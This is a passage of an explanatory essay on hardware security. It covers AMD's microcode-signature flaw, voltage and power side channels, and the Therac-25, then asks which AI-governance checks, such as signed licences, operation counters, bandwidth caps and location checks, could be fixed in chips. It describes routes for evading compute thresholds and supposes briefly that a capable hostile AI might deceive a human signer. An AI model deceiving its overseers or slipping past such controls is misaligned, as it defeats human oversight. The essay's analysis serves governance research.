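AMD's processors, like Intel's, accept microcode updates, and they check a signature to make sure each update comes from AMD. A signature normally covers a short digest of the update instead of the whole file. The check is only safe if nobody can produce a different update with the same digest. Cryptographers design hash functions to have this property without using a secret key.

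AMD computed the digest with AES-CMAC, a message authentication code. Two parties who share a secret key can use such a code to detect whether anyone else has changed their messages. It offers no such protection against someone who has the key. AES-CMAC works through a message one block at a time, and for all but the last block it does this:

new value = AES(old value ⊕ block, K)

Someone who knows K can run AES backwards to find the block that produces any value they want. They can therefore change an update and add a block that keeps the digest the same.

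Every processor that checks updates this way has to contain K, so extracting it from one chip compromises all the others that use it. Google's security researchers found that K was 2b7e151628aed2a6abf7158809cf4f3c, an example key that NIST had printed in both its guidance on CMAC and the AES standard. AMD had reused this key from its first Zen processors until at least the fourth generation, according to extracts from Google's account in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list.

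With the key, the researchers could forge both AMD's public key and the updates. An administrator could then load microcode that AMD had never approved. In a demonstration that Solar Designer had reported a month earlier, they made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. They also had it mark the result as invalid so that correctly written programs would ignore it. An attacker could have used the flaw to break into virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX.

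AES gave the right output every time, so faster or better-shielded AES hardware would not have helped. AMD's mistake was to rely on a property that AES-CMAC does not have. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) found a different mistake with a similar result on AMD's Milan processors. The signature covered the encrypted firmware instead of the decrypted code, and the mistake was in a startup program that no update can change.

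AMD fixed the flaw by replacing the digest calculation with a secure hash function. Solar Designer quotes Google as saying that the fix also required an update to AMD's separate security processor, so that the new check would be in place before anyone could load a forged update.

### What the move removed, left and added

The AES instructions stopped one class of attack, in which the attacker recovers a key by observing which table entries the cipher reads, and they still do. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, lists the instructions, along with bitslicing, among the defences against attackers who watch memory access.

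Other weaknesses remained because Intel moved only the rounds and part of the key expansion into hardware. The program still has to store and load the key, which exposed it to the Downfall attack. The program also chooses the mode of encryption. If it encrypts every block separately under the same key, identical blocks produce identical encrypted blocks, and an observer can see the repetition even though every AES calculation is correct. AMD made the same general kind of mistake with AES-CMAC, because the check's designers relied on AES for security it couldn't provide.

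Hardware AES also kept the leak through power use, since it and software AES both run on circuits whose power use depends on the data. But an attacker no longer needed a probe, because the energy counters, the automatic clock control and the management controller all gave software some view of the processor's power use. Intel added these features to manage power and heat, the gather instruction to make programs faster, and the voltage control to adjust efficiency. They would have been there without the AES instructions, but they gave attackers ways to attack a circuit that had no table lookups to observe.

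Only Plundervolt made the AES circuit give a wrong answer. In the other attacks on keys, the circuit computed correctly, but information leaked by other routes. Checking results against a specification that defines the right output for every input would have caught Plundervolt's voltage errors but would not have revealed any of the leaks.

### What the repairs changed

None of the repairs involved a new AES circuit. They changed microcode, firmware or the operating system.

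| Weakness | Access needed | Time to recover an AES key | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor's energy counters | Ordinary program | 26 to 277 hours | Microcode and Linux driver |
| Clock speed under a power limit | Administrator in the main tests | About 100 hours | Not covered by the repair for the energy counters |
| Management controller's energy readings | Control of the server's software and the controller | More than 400 hours | None, because Intel considers it out of scope |
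| Shared buffer | Ordinary program on the same core | 10 seconds | Microcode |
| Voltage control | Administrator | A couple of minutes | Microcode and BIOS |
| AMD's microcode check | Administrator | Not applicable | Microcode, BIOS and security-processor firmware |

All four repairs in the table needed new microcode. If everything on Intel's and AMD's processors had been as unchangeable as the AES circuit, customers would have had to buy new chips or live with the flaws. But whoever can change the microcode can also undo the protection, and AMD's flaw was in the check that controls which microcode a processor accepts.

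Such repairs can take a long time to reach users. SGX's security must not depend on the operating system, so Intel sends its microcode updates to motherboard makers. The makers have to test the updates separately for each product and distribute them as BIOS updates. Van Schaik and colleagues followed six serious SGX flaws across six motherboard makers. About 52 days after a flaw became public, the makers had released updates for half of their product lines. Many users then had to install the update by hand, and the researchers suspect that many never did.

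Companies that rely on SGX can refuse to serve machines without the latest updates, but they lose customers if they do. PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, accepted machines whose attestation showed they were out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues used known attacks on such machines to extract the keys that decrypt the discs.

AMD's repair was still incomplete on many computers more than a year after Google announced the flaw. According to Ubuntu's security notice *EntrySign* (2026), the flaw affects AMD's server processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and a full fix requires both an operating-system update and a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer. Without the BIOS update, the processor cannot verify the new signature format and so cannot load newer microcode. Updated versions of Linux detect this and load the last compatible microcode, from October 2025, so those machines lack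 any microcode repairs AMD has issued since.

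## Why did AES suit fixed hardware when other functions did not?

Intel and AMD have repeatedly changed the microcode, firmware and drivers around their AES circuits, but the function those circuits compute has stayed the same since 2010. Few functions remain correct and useful for that long. For example, Intel also built instructions for SHA-1, a hash function that cryptographers were already abandoning. Hardware random number generators are hard to test even when new.

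### What AES offered a chip designer

NIST's public standard defines every step of AES, so devices built independently from it will produce the same output for the same key and input. This also makes testing simple. Engineers can give the same data to the circuit and to any trusted AES program, and any difference in output is a fault. NIST also publishes test values, so buyers can check a chip themselves.

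Nobody can test AESENC on all 2²⁵⁶ combinations of grid and round key, but the byte table at its centre has only 256 entries, so testers can check every one. Errors elsewhere rarely go unnoticed, because one wrong bit in an early round changes about half the bits of the final block.

The cipher had also survived years of attack. Cryptographers tried to break one another's designs during NIST's competition, and they had almost ten more years to look for weaknesses before Intel introduced its instructions.

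The algorithm has not changed since, and NIST's 2023 update to the standard improved only the wording and diagrams. Each round also needs little circuitry. Substituting all 16 bytes at once takes 1,872 gates, using one copy per byte of the 117-gate circuit that Käsper and Schwabe started from. Column mixing and exclusive-or need some more gates, and shifting the rows needs only wires. All of this would take up a tiny fraction of a modern processor, which has billions of transistors.

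AES also computes the same function in every application. A given block and key produce the same output whether the block comes from a medical record or a film, and the circuit needs no information about who is using it or why.

That last property is easy to overlook, because engineers tend to worry more about whether a device matches its design. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates a system's requirements, the effects it should have on its surroundings, from its specification, which describes how it works. It reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from failing to verify the system against its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, as in the 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. AMD's misuse of AES-CMAC was the same kind of failure.

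### What Intel froze and what it left to software

Intel had reasons to build as little as possible into fixed hardware. Gueron explains that a new instruction is a long-term commitment, because programs come to depend on it, and that it takes up chip space that other features could use. The designers therefore wanted instructions that would suit the uses of 2010 and remain useful if those uses changed.

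Intel could have built smaller pieces of AES into hardware, with one instruction to replace bytes and another to mix columns. Gueron rejected this because it would have limited the highest possible speed. With the whole round in one instruction, Intel can build a large, fast circuit in one processor and a smaller, slower one in another, and the same program runs on both. Intel made four such instructions, for the ordinary and final rounds of encryption and decryption. A single instruction with settings for these would have made the processor choose between them each time, which could have slowed it down.

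The number of rounds, the mode of encryption and the handling of keys stayed in software. Gueron's 2009 paper describes three kinds of change that this allows:

- **A longer cipher.** If cryptanalysts weakened AES and NIST responded by adding rounds, a program could call AESENC more times. The key-expansion instruction accepts any round constant, a number that makes each round key different, so it could help produce the extra keys as long as the procedure stayed broadly the same.
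- **Larger blocks.** AES is a selection from a wider family of ciphers called Rijndael, which also allows blocks of up to 256 bits. A program can hold a 256-bit block in two halves and compute a round with six instructions. Two exchange bytes between the halves, two rearrange the bytes within each half, and two are ordinary AESENC instructions. The rearranging is necessary because the larger version shifts two of its rows by different amounts.
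- **New designs.** Several candidates in NIST's competition for a new hash function already used AES rounds or parts of them, and could benefit from the instructions' speed and their protection against cache attacks.

Programmers can recover the separate steps from the bundled round. For example, AESDECLAST with a round key of zeros undoes the row shift and the byte replacement. AESENC with another key of zeros then redoes both and mixes the columns, so the net effect is only the column mixing. Gueron used this outside encryption to speed up RAID-6, a storage method that relies on the same arithmetic and can recover data after two disks fail.

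### How AES stands in late 2026

AI has made cryptanalysis much easier, so functions that have withstood long scrutiny now face a new test. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best attack on a version of AES-128 weakened from ten rounds to seven. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Earlier attacks had to try 256 values at one stage and look each one up in a table. Claude found a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one.

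The full cipher remains unbroken, and even the seven-round attack is far from practical. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack requires 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, after the attacker gets the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks under one key. In Intel's 2010 tests, one core encrypted 2.6 gigabytes per second. At that speed, a billion cores would need about eight million years to encrypt those blocks.

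The same model did far more damage to HAWK, a newer proposed method for digital signatures that had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude took about 60 hours to find an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Like AES, HAWK had a public specification and a correct answer for every input. A manufacturer that had relied on those two properties and built the proposed key sizes into a circuit would now have a much weaker product than advertised.

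Confidence in even a finished standard can fall within a few years. NIST approved ML-KEM and ML-DSA in 2024 to protect data and signatures against future quantum computers. Both rely on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that solves some such problems faster than any known method as the keys grow. A group of 21 cryptographers found no practical threat to either standard, since the attack would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions. But Anthropic is now less confident that structured lattices will remain secure in the long run.

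AES's age only partly explains its resilience. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, argues that ciphers like AES have no neat mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit, whereas most public-key schemes, which include signatures, depend on one. Aumasson considers Claude's failure to find a stronger attack on AES perhaps more significant than the attack it found.

The more immediate pressure on AES comes from its block size. There are 2¹²⁸ possible blocks, and after q random blocks the chance that two are identical is roughly q²/2¹²⁹, as long as that chance is small. By 2⁶⁴ blocks it is about 40%, and an observer can start to learn something about the data without breaking the cipher. Careful users change keys long before that, which is a burden for services that encrypt enormous volumes of data. NIST (2024) therefore proposed to standardise Rijndael-256, the version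 of the cipher with 256-bit blocks. *Advances in NIST Symmetric-Key Standards* (Sönmez Turan, 2026) reports that by January 2026 NIST planned to add Rijndael-256 to the AES standard to complement the existing cipher. The work was still going on in June, when NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* (2026) asked for views on a matching version of GCM.

Rijndael-256 shows the limits of the flexibility that Gueron described in Intel's design. The existing instructions can compute it, but Avanzi, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Our comments on Rijndael-256-256 and similar ciphers*, put it at two to five times slower than AES with a key of the same length, because of the extra rearranging. Future processors could have suitable instructions, but machines already sold would still run it more slowly.

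Avanzi and colleagues prefer to build larger ciphers from unmodified AES rounds, with a simple mixing step between them. They still consider the round strong, but call the AES key expansion weak by present standards. Because Intel kept the two separate, a new cipher can use AESENC with round keys from a better procedure. The AEGIS family of ciphers already uses the AES round as its main operation. Meta used AI to test a weakened member of that family in December 2026 and found no weakness in the full version, according to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026).

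Leaving the keys to software also had a drawback, which Downfall exposed. In the discussion that followed the comments to NIST, one participant saw no reason for manufacturers to build instructions for the whole cipher when instructions for single rounds worked so well. Avanzi answered that some systems must keep keys hidden from software, and pointed to Intel's later Key Locker instructions, which carry out a complete AES encryption with a protected key. A designer who wants to hide the key has to build more of the cipher into hardware, and loses some flexibility.

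### SHA-1: correct but no longer secure

SHA-1 reduces a file of any length to a 160-bit digest. It had a public specification, published test values and a small, repetitive structure, so it looked as suitable for hardware as AES. In 2013 Intel announced seven instructions for hash functions, four for SHA-1 and three for its successor SHA-256. One of the SHA-1 instructions computes four of the function's 80 rounds.

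By then, researchers had known for eight years that SHA-1 was weaker than its designers intended. With a good 160-bit hash function, an attacker should need about 2⁸⁰ attempts to find two files with the same digest. In February 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two such files with the equivalent of about 2⁶³ SHA-1 computations, roughly 100,000 times fewer. Aumasson explains that such attacks worked because certain differences between inputs led to predictable differences in the output with unusually high probability. About a week after the announcement, AMD began to sell its first Zen processors, which included SHA-1 instructions.

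The SHA-1 instructions still give the right answer every time. Testing them against the specification cannot reveal the problem, because the specification lacks the property that users wanted. Intel and AMD still had a practical reason to include them, since much existing software used SHA-1. Removing them now would break programs that call them.

The SHA-1 instructions do little harm because software chooses the hash function. A developer can switch to SHA-256 and use the three SHA-256 instructions on the same chip. If a chip instead used a fixed circuit to check its startup code by comparing SHA-1 digests, its owner could not switch to another hash function.

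### Random numbers: no right answer to compare

Security software needs unpredictable numbers, for instance to create keys. The RDSEED instruction supplies them from physical noise inside the processor and sets a flag that shows whether the request succeeded.

In October 2025 an engineer at Meta reported that the RDSEED instruction on AMD's Zen 5 processors could return zero and still signal success. Under some conditions this happened in more than 10% of the apparently successful requests. The flaw affected the 16-bit and 32-bit versions but not the 64-bit version.

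Zero is a valid random number, so no single output could reveal the fault. A working 32-bit generator returns zero about once in every 4.3 billion requests, and the fault became visible only because zeros came up much more often. If AESENC had wrongly returned zero, a single comparison with a software version of AES would have exposed the error.

A generator that produces too many zeros is easy to detect, but one with predictable outputs may not be. If a generator encrypted the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES under a key its manufacturer knew, the results would pass every practical statistical test, yet the manufacturer could predict them all. Nobody can confirm unpredictability from the outputs alone, because it depends on how a device produces its numbers and on who knows what about it.

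AMD repaired RDSEED with microcode updates. Until those arrived, it advised developers to use the 64-bit version or to treat a zero as a failed request. The second workaround discards the occasional genuine zero, which is a negligible loss. A generator with no updatable parts would have needed such workarounds for as long as it was in use.

### The Therac-25: a simple rule moved into software

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it ran the beam at about 100 times the usual current into a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the target was missing, the full beam would reach the patient.

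An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed at least three of them.

In the standard account of the accidents, published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced them to more than one fault. If an operator corrected the treatment type within about eight seconds, the software could move the turntable to the new position but keep the old beam settings. Another fault was that the program checked the turntable's position only when a one-byte variable was not zero. The program added 1 to the variable on every pass, and a byte can count only to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

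The Therac-20 also contained the first of these faults. The fault blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers but injured no one, because the hardware interlocks stopped the beam. Comparing the two machines is unusually close to a controlled test of the same software error with and without a hardware check.

This rule suits a fixed circuit even better than AES does. It has two inputs, whether the current is high and whether the target is in place, and only one of the four combinations is forbidden. An engineer can test all four in a minute, and the rule will stay valid for as long as the machine exists. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the general method, which is to define a region in which the system is safe, such as a range of pressures and temperatures in a nuclear plant, and have a separate guard enforce it.

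Unlike AES, the interlock depends on sensors. If a switch wrongly signals that the target is in place, the circuit will allow the beam. The circuit also cannot check whether the doctor prescribed the right dose, which depends on the patient and can change as medical knowledge does.

### Camera lights: a circuit on the wrong signal

The light beside a laptop camera is supposed to warn the user whenever the camera is on. In 2013, Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway of Johns Hopkins University showed how to record video on older Apple computers with the light off, even though a hardware connection controlled the light.

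The light was wired to the signal that put the image sensor into standby, so that the light went off when the sensor did. But the sensor also had a setting that made it ignore the signal, and the camera's firmware could change that setting. The camera accepted new firmware from the computer without checking who had written it, so an ordinary program could install a version that kept the sensor running with the light off.

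The designers wanted a light that came on whenever the camera was recording. The circuit worked as they had specified, turning the light on whenever the standby signal was off, but that signal was off exactly when the camera was recording only until somebody changed the firmware.

Apple now states that the cameras in its laptops cannot activate without the light turning on. It also says that closing the lid on newer models disconnects the microphone in hardware, and that even software with full control of the operating system or the security chip cannot reconnect it. Apple did not do the same for the camera because a closed lid blocks its view.

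### Conditions for a proposed check

The interlock and the camera light show that a safety check has to control the thing it protects, as the Therac-20's interlocks controlled the beam. Otherwise, a program that gets around the check still gets what the check was supposed to withhold. This condition did not apply to AES, because a program that skips the AES instructions only ends up without encrypted data.

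| Condition | Question about the proposed check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete public specification | Could two teams build it separately and always get the same answers? | AES: the standard defines every step |
| Correct answer for every input | Can a tester tell whether a single output is right? | RDSEED: a zero may or may not be a fault |
| Published test values | Can a buyer compare the chip with known answers? | AES: NIST prints worked examples |
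| Survival of open scrutiny | Have outsiders tried for years to defeat it and failed? | SHA-1: researchers had found weaknesses before Intel announced the instructions |
| Stable rule | Will people want the same rule for the life of the chip? | AES: no technical change since 2001 |
| Small size | Is the circuit small enough to build and examine in full? | Therac-20: two inputs and four cases |
| Same meaning in every application | Is the answer right whoever is using the chip, and for whatever purpose? | Radiation dose: the right amount depends on the patient |
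| No way around it | Does the protected function physically depend on the circuit's answer? | Camera light: the sensor could run while the light was off |

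## Which AI safety checks are specified tightly enough for fixed hardware?

Proposed checks on AI chips range from verifying a signature, which is almost as well defined as encrypting a block, to recognising harmful content, for which nobody has written a complete rule. Here are seven of them, starting with the most exact:

| Check | Input | Decision rule | Can a tester check it exactly? | What needs revising |
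|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on a licence or on model weights | The file, its signature and a public key | Accept if the signature fits the file and the key | Yes | The signature scheme, perhaps once in decades |
| Count of operations | Signals from the arithmetic circuits | Stop when the total passes a limit | Yes, once someone has defined an operation | The limit, every year or two |
| Cap on data leaving the chip | Bytes passing through a port | Block or slow traffic above a limit | Yes | The limit, when normal use changes |
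| Limit on linked chips | The signed identity of the chip at the other end | Full speed for chips on a list, low speed for others | Yes | The list, when a chip fails, and the speed limit, as training methods improve |
| Location | Reply times to several servers | Allow if the times prove the chip is in a permitted area | Partly, because a slow reply proves nothing | The permitted area, when export rules change |
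| Whether a workload is AI training | Power use, network traffic and processor activity | A trained classifier | No, only error rates on samples | The classifier, with each new kind of model |
| Whether content or behaviour is harmful | Text, images or actions, and their context | A trained classifier or a person's judgement | No, because people disagree about the right answer | The classifier and the policy, continually |

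Some less exact checks are closer to deployment than the most exact ones. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms by readiness. Cloud providers can already classify workloads if their customers cooperate, using data they collect for billing and fraud detection. A tamper-resistant operation counter still needs years of research and development. Governments that want results soon will probably start with less exact checks, which they can run in software.

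### Signatures and counters

A signature check is a function with a yes-or-no output:

valid = Verify(file, signature, public key)

In ECDSA, a widely used scheme, the signature is a pair of numbers, r and s. The chip computes a digest of the file, then uses the digest, the two numbers and the public key to find a point on an elliptic curve. It accepts the signature if the point's first coordinate matches r. A public standard defines every step, so testers can find mistakes quickly. In April 2022 Oracle fixed a flaw that had made several versions of Java accept a signature of two zeros for any file. The programmers had left out the step that rejects zeros, an error that a single test would have exposed.

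The same check works for a model's weights. If anyone changes one bit of the file, the digest changes and the signature no longer matches. But the check only establishes that a particular signer approved a particular file. A developer who rounds the weights to save memory needs a new signature, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. A dangerous model passes if the signer approved it by mistake.

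The signature scheme may also have to change, because a large enough quantum computer would break ECDSA, and a fixed circuit could not switch to another scheme.

Counting operations is nearly as exact, but someone first has to decide what to count. A chip often multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third in one step, which could count as one operation or two. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, which could be counted or left out. Many can also work with 16-bit, 8-bit or shorter numbers, and operations on these could count the same as operations on longer numbers or less. A regulator can settle these questions by defining an operation, and a tester can then run a program with a known number of operations and compare that number with the chip's count.

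Deciding which operations belong to the same training run is harder. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a single chip would need about 7,900 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a threshold often used in proposals for regulating AI. Developers reach such totals by linking tens of thousands of chips, so one chip's counter can't show whether a training run has passed the threshold. The check has to combine the counts from all the chips without counting any operation twice, and it has to reliably distinguish one run from another.

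The limit itself can go in the signed licence instead of the circuit, much as Intel built the AES round into hardware and left the number of rounds to software.

### Data, links and location

Counting the bytes that leave a chip is simpler than counting operations, because everyone agrees on what a byte is. One purpose of a cap on those bytes would be to stop someone from copying a model's weights. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights, and all outgoing traffic passes through one port. At a gigabyte per second, someone could copy the weights in 17 minutes. To make the theft take a year, the cap would have to be about 32 kilobytes per second. But if the chips behind that port write 10,000 words or word fragments per second for customers, at four bytes each, ordinary answers need 40 kilobytes per second. The circuit can enforce either cap perfectly, but it can't distinguish weights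 from answers.

A limit on links between chips is meant to stop people from building a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. In one version that Ansari describes, a chip communicates at full speed only with a fixed set of approved chips, called a pod. Another, which came out of a US government request for comment, would limit traffic outside the pod to less than one gigabyte per second. Each chip would check the signed identity of the chip at the other end against a list, so the rule needs only a signature check and a byte counter. The list would have to change whenever the owner replaced a failed chip.

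Whether this rule would prevent large training runs depends on how often the pods exchange updates. For a model with 10 billion weights of two bytes each, a full set of updates is 20 gigabytes, which takes 20 seconds to send between pods at one gigabyte per second. If a training step takes a few seconds and the pods exchange updates after every step, the chips spend most of their time waiting, but the delay hardly matters if each pod trains alone for several hundred steps between exchanges. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. He found no analysis of what speed limit would stop frontier training but still allow other large scientific computations.

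Checks on location rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that whatever signed it is within 1,500 kilometres. A slower reply could mean that the chip is farther away or that the network is busy. Several servers around the world can narrow down the chip's location, but somebody has to decide what happens to a chip if every reply is too slow to prove anything. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

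The location calculation is exact, but the risk depends more on who uses the chip than on where it is. A customer in a country that cannot legally buy the chip may be able to rent time on one elsewhere, and the location check would correctly show that the chip had not moved.

### Recognising AI training

Classifiers that detect AI training combine several signals, such as power use, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the processor cores are, because no single measurement separates training from other heavy computing. Climate models and molecular simulations, for example, also use a lot of power for long periods. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data including records from an MIT supercomputer identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

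The classifier may not be accurate enough for a check that stops jobs automatically. Suppose it correctly identifies 95% of training runs and 95% of other jobs, and that 100 of every 10,000 jobs are training runs. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one flag in six would be correct. An investigator could sort through these flags, but a circuit that halted every flagged job would also stop the ones flagged by mistake.

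The 95% figure also comes from users who were not trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on workloads disguised as something else. Accuracy is already lower when a user spreads training across several cloud providers, because each provider sees only part of it.

The workloads that count as training are also changing. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then trains on the ones that score well, which means much of the computation looks like ordinary use. Chipmakers who built in a classifier before this method became common would have trained it on older examples and could not retrain it.

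### Judging harm

A worried parent and someone planning a murder could ask, in identical words, which household chemicals produce a poisonous gas when mixed. A check based only on the wording has to treat them alike. Context helps, but it consists of claims that a chip cannot verify, such as the user's profession. An AI agent's behaviour is just as ambiguous, since deleting a thousand files may be sabotage or what the user requested.

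Testers can measure how often a classifier agrees with human reviewers, but the reviewers disagree with one another, and their instructions change with the law, new dangers and public opinion. This check therefore fails almost every condition that AES met. Better engineering of the circuit would not remove these failures, because they come from the task itself.

### How compute thresholds drift

A check can be easy to specify and still measure the wrong thing. A limit on the number of operations used to train a model is the clearest example. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This number is a proxy for the model's capabilities, which are much harder to measure, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less computation.

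Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and related it to training compute:

C = k log F + b

Here C is the capability score and F is the number of training operations. The constant k determines how much extra compute raises the score, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need exp(Δb / k) times fewer operations to reach the same score. Ho and colleagues put k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, so the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

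This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from no improvement to a factor of 50. It relies on a value of k from only three families of Llama models with four models each, and Ho and colleagues had to assume that k is the same for small and large training runs.

Other estimates are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an efficiency gain of about three times a year, and adds that computation per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year as hardware improves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. Their largest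 runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the European threshold. They also covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Even the lowest of these rates would matter over the life of a chip:

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Compute after three years for what once took 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 times | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
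| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² |

A regulator who wants to keep covering models of the same capability therefore has to lower the threshold every year. But the compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. For that reason, some researchers want the European Union to raise its threshold to 10²⁶. Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on whether the law is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger or only the most advanced models of the day, and that choice can't be made in hardware.

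The higher threshold would already miss many leading models. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that the disclosure covers only most of the models, so the most capable ones may still have exceeded the threshold.

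Developers can also stay below a threshold without inventing anything. Ansari lists four ways that other researchers have identified:

- **Fine-tuning:** a developer improves an existing model with a short training run that stays under the limit.
- **Reuse:** a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and acquires some of its abilities.
- **Expansion:** a developer trains a model below the limit and enlarges it afterwards.
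- **Inference:** a developer lets the finished model compute for longer on each answer instead of training it more.

In each case, an operation counter could correctly count the operations in the run it was monitoring. The mistake is assuming that all the model's abilities came from that run.

AI companies are discussing a measure closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that they adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A company would not go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anyone with the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate the loss exactly, and it falls whether the model improves through more compute or better algorithms. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. He notes that pretraining loss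 does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss would not cover abilities that a developer added then.

### Could safety itself have a specification?

These checks all test something other than safety, such as a signature, a count or a location. The most ambitious alternative is to write down what "safe" means and build hardware that runs only programs proved to meet that definition. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call this provably compliant hardware. Each program would come with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, and the chip would not run it if the proof was missing or wrong.

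Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on the difference between finding a proof and checking one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so finding the right one can be extremely hard. Checking a proof only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. They cite a program of about 300 lines that can check any proof in the standard foundations of mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length. A proof checker would suit fixed hardware almost as well as AES does, because its rules are explicit, every input has one right answer, and it is small enough for engineers to examine in full.

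Requiring a proof would also protect against a very capable and hostile AI. A signature only shows that someone approved a program, and a clever AI might persuade or deceive the signer. A proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it, so people could accept proofs from an AI they did not trust. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard steps were writing suitable programs and proving things about them, and they expected AI to take them over. AI systems have since become much better at both, so the proposal is more practical now.

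One proposal describes a series of barriers that could stop a terrorist group from making a virus. An AI for biochemical design would produce only designs proved safe for humans, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would each require a proof of safety before operating. GPUs would run only AI programs certified as safe.

But nobody can yet state what most of these proofs should prove. A typical specification has this form:

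for every permitted input, the program's output satisfies condition S

For access to a computer, S is easy to write: nobody gets in without valid credentials. For the DNA machine, S has to separate the sequences that could harm people from those that could not, and biologists do not know enough to do this for every possible sequence. Using a list of known dangerous sequences instead would make the proof possible, but the proof would not cover a new virus. This is the same gap between specification and requirement that Bloomfield and Rushby found behind aircraft accidents.

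Tegmark and Omohundro set aside the difficult question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct." They recommend starting with problems that are already well specified, such as keeping intruders out of computers and protecting private messages. People would write the specifications, and AI would help make sure nothing was missing.

The proposal would also exclude most current AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that programs with such proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify, and AI accelerators mostly run neural networks. Accelerators could still require proof of something narrow, such as that a program stays within its own part of memory, but that would not show whether the model gives dangerous advice.

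### Keeping judgements of harm off the chip

A more modest approach is to let the chip enforce exact limits and leave the rest to people. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, work this out in a mathematical model for governing AI agents. At regular intervals, the people whom an agent affects decide whether it may keep running. Each contributes units of a special currency for or against, and the model measures the support on each side like this:

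support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the individual contributions. If five supporters give 4 units each, their support is (5 × √4)² = 100. A single objector who gives 36 units counts for 36. The agent may run, even though the objector gave more than all the supporters together, because the formula gives more weight to broad backing than to wealth.

The result determines a compute budget, which grows with the margin of support but cannot exceed a ceiling that safety evaluators set separately. An authority then signs a licence that specifies the model, the budget and the period. The chip verifies the signature, counts down the budget and stops the agent when none is left, without contacting anyone. Chandra and colleagues stress that the budget must be in units that hardware can count, such as operations or running time.

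After the run, the chip can attest which model ran and how much compute it used, but not whether the agent did any harm. "Hardware cannot produce this", Chandra and colleagues write. An audit or a court-like process has to decide instead, and its decision can be appealed. If it finds harm, the company that ran the agent loses a deposit, which goes to the people harmed.

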